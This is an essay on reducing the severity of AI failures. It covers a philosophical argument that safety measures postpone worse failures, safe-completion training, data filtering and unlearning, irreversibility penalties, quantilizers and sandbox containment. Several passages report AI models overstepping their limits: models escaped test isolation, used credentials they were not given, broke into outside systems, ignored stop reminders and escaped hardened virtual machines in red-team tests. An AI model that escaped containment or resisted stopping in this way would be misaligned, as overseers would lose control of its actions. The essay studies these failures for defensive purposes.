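Rules can limit compensation if they cover everyone who might respond to them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can backfire, but suitable standards for both companies improve both safety and performance compared with no regulation.

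### The argument that safety measures postpone a worse failure

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) predicted that confining AI and engineering it for safety would at best delay serious problems. In *AI safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that the delay itself could do harm.

One argument begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. The argument then applies the same reasoning to AI.

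1. A safety failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. AI will probably be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
4. If an action makes the expected outcome worse, people should not take it.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so none of the 2026 incidents comes close. Their argument doesn't apply to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more powerful. They present the argument as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion few people will accept, and ask critics to say which premise is false.

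The second premise resembles the claim that severity rises with capability, so anyone who accepts that claim has to find the argument's fault elsewhere or show that something other than capability can limit severity.

### Optimism, holism and mitigation

Optimists argue that failure is not certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can become. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the board itself, while causing damage takes no such precision. More capable AI could help with safety, but even if safety and danger grew at the same rate on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety, and the later this happened, the more powerful AI would be.

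These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't prove that failure is certain. So far, reliability has not become steadily harder to improve, at least on Anthropic's test of destructive actions. The failure rate fell about threefold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then tenfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. However, this is a single test of three models, and preventing a catastrophe for decades would require a failure rate far below Mythos Preview's 0.8 per cent.

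Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but say that total harm is what matters. One version of this reply is that people learn from failures. The philosophers respond that if safety measures are a mistake on one climb, they are a mistake on every climb. This response is unconvincing because it treats each climb separately, while the reply is about what people carry over from one climb to the next.

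Another version of holism uses an example to show why the first failure can be a poor guide to the total harm. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly but cuts the total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save the village. They doubt that AI is similar, because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones, and because AI that seems safe might attract more funding and make the final disaster come sooner. They conclude that such cases need careful weighing. A third version of holism holds that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, but they consider this too speculative to rely on.

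Mitigation means making the fall less damaging, for instance with a net. The philosophers respond that damage is usually harder to undo than to cause, and that some of it, such as loss of life, is permanent. They also argue that mitigation could make the timing of failure less predictable, which matters if severity grows quickly. Suppose severity is 1 in the first year and doubles every year. A failure certain to come in the third year does 4 units of harm. One equally likely to come in the first year or the fifth does 8.5 units on average, though the average date is the same.

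They concede that ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs remain worthwhile unless those measures speed up the development of more powerful AI. They also concede that a climber might be better off with handles fixed to the rock, since handles make a fall less likely and give her something to grab on the way down. The argument is therefore weakest against measures that reduce both the rate and the severity of failures.

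### A five-year test

A small model shows which assumptions the argument needs. Severity is 1 in the first year and doubles every year, reaching 16 in the fifth, and p is the chance of a failure in each year. If only the first failure counts,

expected harm = p × [1 + 2(1 − p) + 4(1 − p)² + 8(1 − p)³ + 16(1 − p)⁴]

The powers of (1 − p) appear because a first failure in the third year, for example, requires two years without one. If failures can recur and all of them count, expected harm is p × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), or 31p.

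The fourth column of the table makes failure certain by adding the assumption that any AI that has not failed in the first four years will fail in the fifth.

| Yearly chance of failure | At least one failure in five years | Harm if only the first counts | Harm if only the first counts and failure is certain | Harm if every failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| 25% | 76% | 3.3 | 7.1 | 7.75 |
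| 10% | 41% | 2.2 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 23% | 1.3 | 13.7 | 1.55 |

The reasoning about the climber follows from its assumptions. If failure is certain and only the first failure counts, every improvement in safety makes things worse.

If a failure isn't certain, modest improvements in safety can still raise expected harm, but large ones lower it. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 25 per cent raises expected harm from 2.5 to 3.3 units, while cutting it to 5 per cent lowers the harm to 1.3. At 5 per cent, the first failure, if it comes, is worse on average than at 50 per cent (5.8 units compared with 2.6), but there is a 77 per cent chance that no failure happens in the five years.

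The effect on expected harm also depends on the starting point. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 50 per cent, it has to fall below about 12 per cent before expected harm drops below its original level, but if it starts at 25 per cent, any reduction lowers expected harm.

When every failure counts, every improvement helps, whatever the starting point. This requires only that each year's chance of failure, averaged over everything that might have happened in earlier years, is p. Failures don't have to be independent, because expected harms add up even when failures tend to come together.

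The truth may lie between these cases, because people may learn something from a failure without ending the danger. Suppose that after the first failure, the yearly chance falls to a fraction r of its earlier level. Then

expected harm = (1 − r) × harm if only the first counts + r × harm if every failure counts

With r at 0.1, cutting the yearly chance from 50 to 25 per cent lowers expected harm slightly, from 3.80 to 3.74. The cut would raise expected harm only if the first failure removed more than about 90 per cent of the later risk, so in this model a little remaining risk is enough to make even a modest safety measure worthwhile.

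A longer period strengthens the philosophers' case. Over ten years, with only the first failure counting and severity still doubling, the yearly chance would have to fall from 50 per cent to about 0.5 per cent before safety measures reduced expected harm. A ceiling on severity weakens their case. If severity in the five-year model stopped rising at 4, halving the yearly chance from 50 to 25 per cent would raise expected harm only from 1.88 to 1.93, and cutting it to 10 per cent would lower expected harm to 1.16. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until AI can cause that much damage.

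### Whether a small failure would stop the climb

The first failure could be the only one that counts, either because it destroys everything or because it leads people to stop. An early, mild failure would not destroy everything, so the case for letting it happen depends on people stopping afterward.

Cappelen and Hawthorne develop this idea with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing happens, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend that people who think a ban on more powerful AI is the best hope put more effort into accident leveraging, which means working to ensure that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, since an accident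 does direct harm and may barely change the chance of a ban.

Published replies have focused on this follow-up paper. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred agree that preventing accidents might make a ban less likely, but argue that preventing minor accidents also teaches people how to prevent major ones. They doubt that making serious accidents more likely is permissible for the sake of a distant and uncertain benefit. An accident might also fail as a warning. Companies could dismiss a small one as a technical fault, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive AI system might cause no accidents until it was too powerful to stop. They suggest that unemployment caused by automation would build more support for a ban.

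Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that accident leveraging means working harder to turn an accident into effective policy once it has happened, not causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. This answers the ethical objection but makes the proposal much milder than the climber argument's conclusion that people should withhold the chalk.

Another critic, Svarc, argues that they have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. They replied that they claim only a considerable chance that alignment will fail. That chance is enough to make AI dangerous, but the strongest form of the climber argument requires failure to be nearly certain.

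A few weeks after Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had entered real organisations' systems, it was not slowing its development broadly, according to Axios. It did change its safeguards, and OpenAI was delaying a model because of its possible hacking abilities. This suggests that companies learn something from small failures but keep building more capable models, although an accident that killed thousands of people might lead to a much stronger reaction.

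People also have to see failures to learn from them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that safety-critical fields stay safe by preserving ways to report, challenge and recover from mistakes, rather than by eliminating mistakes. The paper warns that AI could erode those abilities. In the five-year model, that would keep both r and the total harm from repeated failures high.

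### Delay without more capability

Some safety measures delay failure without giving AI time to become more powerful. When the abstract by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne appeared on LessWrong, one reader objected that they had overlooked what the reader considered the central safety proposal, pausing AI development. A pause is more like asking the climber to stay where she is than giving her chalk. While it lasts, the premise that safety measures lead to a more powerful first failure does not hold.

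It is less clear whether a slowdown reduces the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI development in which the monthly risk of catastrophe rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. If developers slow down, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spend more months there. The delay reduces the overall risk only if the added knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months raise it.

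The same break-even condition applies here, with months in place of uses. Suppose developers would spend three months at a given level of capability, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each month, for a total risk of 5.9 per cent. If they take six months instead, the monthly risk has to fall to about 1 per cent to break even. The total risk falls to 4.7 per cent if the extra safety knowledge brings the monthly risk down to 0.8 per cent, but rises to 8.7 per cent if the monthly risk falls only to 1.5 per cent.

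A pause in capability research avoids part of this problem if developers also stop using the most dangerous models, because safety research can continue while exposure is low. But the pause must last long enough for the research to produce something useful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that developers would hold back for long, because researchers will keep trying to make their systems more powerful while those systems seem safe.

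## Lowering severity by changing the model

If developers keep building more capable models, they could still try to make each failure less harmful. The argument's fourth premise is that they can't do this without giving up much of the capability that makes a model useful. An internal limit that made failures less severe while leaving the model nearly as useful would count against this premise.

Such a limit has to keep working after the model has gone wrong, as a seat belt works after the brakes have failed. If one fault in training removed both the model's good behaviour and the limit, the limit would be missing just when people needed it.

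### Keeping less hazardous material on site

Chemical engineers have a design tradition, now called inherently safer design, that meets both conditions. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, he suggested eliminating hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. For example, a plant might store less of a flammable liquid or switch to a less dangerous one. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, which looks back at the 1974 explosion at an English chemical plant, gives four ways to do this: substitute, minimise, moderate and simplify.

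If a tank holds a tenth as much, at most a tenth as much can leak, whatever the cause. This limit doesn't depend on an alarm or an alert operator. Storing less can also save money, because smaller stocks need smaller equipment. But a refinery can't do without fuel, and a plant that stores less may need more deliveries, which moves some of the risk onto the roads.

The hazard in an AI model comes from its knowledge and skills. Detailed facts about particular pathogens could be removed with little loss, much as a plant could replace a hazardous solvent, because few users need them. Programming skill is harder to give up because the same skill makes the model both useful and hazardous.

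### Rewarding safer answers

OpenAI has lowered severity without removing knowledge from its models. Its earlier training taught models to either answer a request in full or refuse it, based mostly on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. When a model trained this way misjudges a user's intent, it may fully answer a harmful request.

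Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests safer alternatives. It then practises on many requests, and training reinforces the answers that earn a high reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. An answer that keeps to OpenAI's content policy scores 1 for safety, a severe violation scores 0, and a mild violation scores something in between. Suppose that full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. A slightly too detailed answer that scored 0.8 and 0.5 would earn 0.4, so the model also learns that a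 mild violation is better than a severe one. Training on a simple choice between answering and refusing does not teach this.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in the first pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking had the new safety training but also differed from o3 in many other ways. Another model graded the harmfulness of each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was.

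In both pairs, the unsafe answers from the model with the new training were less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high in harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so it must have given over 65 per cent fewer moderate and high-harm answers than o3.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the first pair of models, the new training cut the share of answers they considered clearly unsafe by a third. They found the newly trained model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent.

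Failure rate and severity can also move in opposite directions. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the automated grader marked the safe-completion model in the first pair as failing slightly more often than its counterpart. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less harmful. A test that only counted failures would have made the new method look worse.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of the fourth premise. GPT-5 was more capable than o3, yet its failures were milder and people found it more useful. But the evidence is about text, and nobody tested how much harm a user could do with the answers.

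Safe-completion training limits the harm when a model misjudges a request but still applies its policy. It probably does much less against a jailbreak that makes the model disregard the policy, because the model can still produce the detailed answer. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the strongest model kept more than 90% of its performance when jailbroken.

A single fault could also remove both the limit and the good behaviour, since the same training produces them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that a model can lack a trained safeguard while keeping its skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an early variant of the OpenAI model with the external biology filters switched off. The variant was still highly capable, but it rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported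 the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of safeguards intended for the public had refused throughout. SecureBio counted refusals and did not grade how harmful the answers were.

### Hiding knowledge and removing it

A model can't reveal a fact it never learned, even if its safety training fails. Developers can filter dangerous text out of the training data, or they can try to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning is attractive because it avoids another training run, which *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) says can cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

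However, unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this with facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. A model that had lost the facts would have had to guess, but the models scored at least 88 per cent of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

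Newer work has found similar problems. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a common unlearning method reduced a model's accuracy on biosecurity questions to 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. Three rounds of retraining raised it to 51 per cent, though the paper's own method resisted the retraining. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that models can also reveal supposedly unlearned facts when questions reach them by a different chain of reasoning.

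Filtering the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On one test of knowledge related to biological threats, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much text as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

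Filtering can also leave much of a model's dangerous knowledge in place. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. Filtering reduced the model's accuracy on related questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25, so it removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on the harmless tests.

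A more precise filter can remove more of the dangerous material and less of the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, so a biology article could stay in the training data without its medical passages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the difference in computing was about 30 times. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

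Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, although the argument would lead us to expect larger models to be harder to limit. A filtered model still learns some medicine as it grows, but much more slowly than an unfiltered one. The models were all far smaller than the leading ones, so the trend may not continue.

At least one developer already filters its data in this way. OpenAI reports in its documentation for a downloadable model that it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

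### How well removal survives further training

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so researchers measure how much training it takes to restore what the developer removed.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead reserved a small part of the model for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only that part, and the rest of the model was trained on other subjects with that part switched off. At the end, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The table gives the number of tokens each model needed to regain the level of an unfiltered one.

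| Method | Medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | Biology (Shilov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 13 million |
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 85–92 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | – |
| Filtering plus suppression | 2.09 million | – |
| Deleting reserved parameters | – | 92 million |

The numbers can't be compared across columns, because the models, texts and targets differed. In the medicine column, unlearning looks slightly better than filtering because Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning to a model already trained on filtered data.

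Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone. Yet restoring it took only 2.09 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model. Someone with suitable data could restore the lost performance at a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model.

The reserved parameters resisted further training no better than the strictest filter did. But they tolerate labelling mistakes better, because unlabelled biology text still tended to change the reserved part. They also preserved more knowledge of other subjects for the same loss of biology, though training took about 6 per cent more computing. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made of many specialised sub-networks, moving hazardous knowledge into ones that a developer can remove.

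Restoring knowledge can be very cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences rather than text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with model size. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even for the largest models.

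Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the public biosecurity questions and texts they used are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, and that the larger collection these came from cost over $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to restore dangerous knowledge to a model would have to find or write the text, which takes expertise. This is much easier where the data is already public.

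Removal can also damage useful knowledge close to the target. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, performance on biology questions fell about a seventh as much as performance on medical ones. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that standard tests can miss such damage, because few of their questions are about closely related subjects. A vaccine researcher, for example, might notice a loss that didn't show up in general exam scores.

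### When the model can look it up

Filtering facts out of a model's training data does little good if someone can supply them in the prompt, just as taking a chemical off a site does little good if a pipeline can deliver it on demand. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included the paper's abstract, which shows that they could still understand facts they hadn't learned.

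Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little uplift if it only retrieves what the user could have found anyway. This is less reassuring for a capable model, which can also explain what it retrieves, combine it with other documents and correct the user's misunderstandings. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers can also keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

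Filtering survives a failure better than safe-completion training does. A jailbreak that defeats every refusal does not restore the facts that were filtered out, and neither does a fault in refusal training.

But filtering works only where a dangerous ability comes from a small, separate body of text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Filtering would have done little about the 2026 incidents, in which Anthropic's models entered real systems using basic methods. A model that knew too little to use those methods would also be much less useful to programmers.

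### Stopping on request

Agents need limits on what they do as well as on what they know. The simplest is to stop when told.

An agent trained only to finish its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it earns no reward for an unfinished task. A developer could reward it for stopping, but if that reward is too large, the agent gains by provoking people into stopping it. The aim is an agent that neither resists a stop order nor tries to bring one about. Such an agent could be just as useful while it is running.

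The replays of the 2026 incidents offer some evidence that this can work after a failure. An operator's note always ended Opus 4.7's activity against the company, but the reminder to Mythos 5 soon lost its effect. A stop order also cannot undo damage already done.

Obeying a stop order is a kind of good behaviour, so a single fault in training could remove it along with the model's other good behaviour. A model that has learned to treat instructions as obstacles may treat a stop order as one too.

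### Preferring steps that can be undone

Training can also make an agent reluctant to do anything irreversible, even when nobody is watching. One method subtracts a penalty from the agent's score:

score = task reward − β × lost reachability

Reachability measures how easily the agent can get to a given state of the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines it, in the simplest case, as γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the state and γ is slightly below 1. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty compares what the agent can reach after its action with what it could have reached from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. β sets how heavily the penalty weighs lost reachability.

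Suppose an agent earns 5 points for freeing disk space by deleting a file, γ is 0.9, β is 10, and the penalty depends only on this file. If the agent could restore the file from a backup in five steps, reachability falls from 1 to 0.59 and the penalty is 4.1 points. The agent gains 0.9 points overall, so it deletes the file. Without a backup, reachability falls to 0 and the penalty is 10 points, so the agent keeps the file.

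An agent can also learn from experience which changes are hard to reverse. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes a measure that tends to rise when the agent takes a step it can't easily undo. It describes earlier work in which an agent also learned to return its surroundings to their starting state. If the agent expected that a step would leave it unable to do this, the step was probably irreversible.

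These penalties could make many accidents less severe, because they apply to any irreversible step, including ones the developer never thought to forbid. But they miss harms that leave everything in place. If an agent copies a company's customer records, the penalty is close to zero because every file is still there, yet nobody can make the information private again. Useful work also involves many irreversible steps, such as sending an email or paying a bill, so a large β makes an agent overly cautious, while a small one offers little protection.

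The penalty also depends on the agent's understanding of its situation. An agent that believed its surroundings were simulated, as Mythos 5 did, might calculate almost no penalty because it would think nothing real could be lost. The same mistake would then both cause the failure and disable the limit.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

A quantilizer limits severity differently, by not always choosing the action that looks best. It starts with a base distribution, which describes how often a trusted source, such as a group of careful employees, would take each possible action. It then ranks the actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to its frequency in the base distribution.

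*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula for these probabilities. It follows from the formula that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and therefore

expected harm ≤ expected harm of the base distribution ÷ q

Suppose employees have 1,000 equally common ways of freeing space on a server, ranked by how much space they free. Usefulness rises evenly from 1 point for the lowest-ranked way to 1,000 for the highest. The highest-ranked way deletes the customer records and costs $1 million, while the others do no harm.

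| How the agent chooses | Chance of deleting the records | Expected harm | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 500 |
| From the top 50% | 0.2% | $2,000 | 750 |
| From the top 10% | 1% | $10,000 | 950 |
| From the top 1% | 10% | $100,000 | 995 |
| Always the top action | 100% | $1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Choosing at random from the top 10 per cent of actions, instead of always taking the top one, gives up 5 per cent of the usefulness and removes 99 per cent of the expected harm. It also sets a limit that, unlike most, holds even when the agent's goals are wrong. An agent with a completely mistaken idea of what is useful could make the harmful action at most ten times as likely as choosing at random from all the actions would.

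Quantilizers lose more performance when good solutions are rare, because the factor 1/q limits the probability of good results as strictly as that of bad ones. If only one in 1,000 of the employees' approaches solves a difficult problem, an agent that chooses from the top 10 per cent will solve it at most 1 per cent of the time. The loss is therefore smallest on work that people already do well, and largest on the problems for which someone would want a more capable model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly does not expect it to be worthwhile to make agents optimise less strongly, because doing so restricts all of an agent's planning and execution.

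The same document describes a more targeted option, in which training ignores outcomes beyond a short time horizon. The agent then gets no reward for long-term schemes but can still do well on short tasks. In one set of experiments, this prevented language model agents from learning multi-step ways to exploit flaws in their reward. The method makes an agent less useful to the extent that its work needs long-term planning.

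A quantilizer keeps expected harm low only if harmful actions are rare in its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where trusted distributions would come from. If ten of the 1,000 actions were as harmful as the worst one and all ranked near the top, the expected harm from choosing among the top 10 per cent would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Misuse causes the same problem, because the range of things people would do when asked to write malicious software is harmful before the quantilizer selects from it.

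The protection also weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose a harmful plan takes six steps, and an employee would take the harmful option one time in ten at each step, so would complete the plan one time in a million. If the harmful option always ranks in the top 10 per cent, an agent that chooses from the top 10 per cent at every step will complete the plan every time. Choosing among whole plans would limit the chance to 1 in 100,000, but this requires a trusted range of six-step plans. It would be very hard to supply a range of whole plans for an agent that takes more than a thousand actions, as Mythos 5 did.

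A fault in training could also remove a quantilizer if the model has to learn to choose its actions at random. A developer could avoid this by having the model only propose actions while ordinary software makes the random choice. The limit would then not depend on the model's good behaviour, but it would be outside the model.

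## Lowering severity outside the model

Spending limits, backups and fixes to flaws in third-party software work the same way whether or not a model's training has gone wrong. They limit the damage after a model fails without changing what the model can do, and each leaves some kinds of harm untouched.

### The containment building

Nuclear power is a closer precedent than cars, because the hazard of a reactor grows with its useful output. A more powerful reactor holds more radioactive material and gives off more heat after shutdown. One that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat in operation still produces about 200 just after it shuts down, because radioactive decay continues. Without cooling, that heat is enough to melt the fuel. Engineers can't remove this hazard and keep the power, so they put the reactor inside a building of steel and thick concrete, which holds in material that escapes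 from the core.

Safety analysts estimate the chance of core damage separately from the chance of a release after core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses benchmarks of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and one large early release in 100,000. ("Early" means before people nearby have had time to leave.) One formula connects the two figures:

frequency of large early releases = frequency of core damage × chance of such a release after core damage

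The NRC's benchmarks imply a value of 1 in 10 for the last term. A country with 100 reactors that only just met both benchmarks could expect one damaged core per century and one large early release per thousand years.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted inside a containment structure, yet very little radioactive material reached the public. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, had no comparable structure. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, three cores melted, and their containment structures leaked.

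How well a containment building protects against an accident also depends on the reactor's size. Early US regulators treated the building as a last barrier that would hold whatever happened inside. In the mid-1960s, as electricity companies ordered much larger reactors, experts realised that a melted core in one of these could produce enough heat to breach the building. Regulators then put more weight on emergency cooling, which keeps the core from melting.

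The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A model that plans might look for the weakest part of its containment, which a melted core doesn't do. Electricity leaves a nuclear plant by cable while the radioactive material stays behind, so the operator can seal the building and still sell the electricity. A model's useful and harmful outputs leave by the same route, and an agent cut off from every outside system can't do most of the work people want from it. A model can also be copied onto a disk, unlike a reactor.

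The calculations are also harder for AI. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes the company's work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. The company doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power or aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

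### Permissions and budgets

The limits closest to the model are the ones a company sets when it gives an agent a job. A purchasing agent that has a prepaid card with $500 on it can't spend more than that from the card, however badly it misreads its instructions. A more capable agent would have the same limit, provided it couldn't get another card. But the limit covers only the money on the card. The agent could still agree by email to a $50,000 contract, or send a customer's address to the wrong supplier.

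Limiting an agent's speed helps when someone checks its work. If an agent may delete at most 20 records an hour and a person checks every four hours, it can delete no more than 80 records between checks.

A company that limits each agent also needs a limit for the whole group, because ten thousand agents with $500 each could lose $5 million. OpenAI has already used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

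Permissions are less dependable when an agent can gain new ones as it works, as early versions of Mythos Preview did when they found credentials that Anthropic had withheld. One remedy is to leave fewer credentials to find. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or to its models' weights (their parameters). It also required internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating.

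### Isolated environments

Isolating a model limits the harm it can do to systems outside the boundary. The model can still damage everything inside, and its output can cause harm outside later, for example when a programmer installs code that contains a mistake by the model.

After its July incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and that one wrong setting was enough to remove it. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, while it added more layers. A classifier, an automated system that sorts activity into categories, now detects attempts to break out of a test environment and any unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger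 isolation and has its unreleased models try to escape, so staff can fix the weaknesses the models find.

Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found several wrong settings that models had used. None caused damage outside the test environment.

Organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced filters now have to follow similar rules. Before every evaluation, they must check that the model is isolated. They must also monitor its actions in real time and confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere for one when it doesn't. Limits must be written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. A statement such as "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead a model to doubt that what it sees is real.

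OpenAI had controls meant to keep its models off the internet, but in July 2026 the models got past them during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain its strongest models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training. Each job now runs with restricted permissions inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that separates the job from the real one), and another barrier cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

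OpenAI uses its strongest models to test these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the testing agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between supposedly separate tasks. The agents found these flaws in an environment that OpenAI was strengthening after a serious breach, so there may well be others.

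Isolation is also suitable for only part of a model's life cycle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides that cycle into three stages. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
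| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

In the second stage, the model can access the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. An AI developer removes much of its strongest barrier when the model starts doing useful work, whereas a reactor's containment building stays in place while the reactor generates power.

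### Stopping a run and undoing its effects

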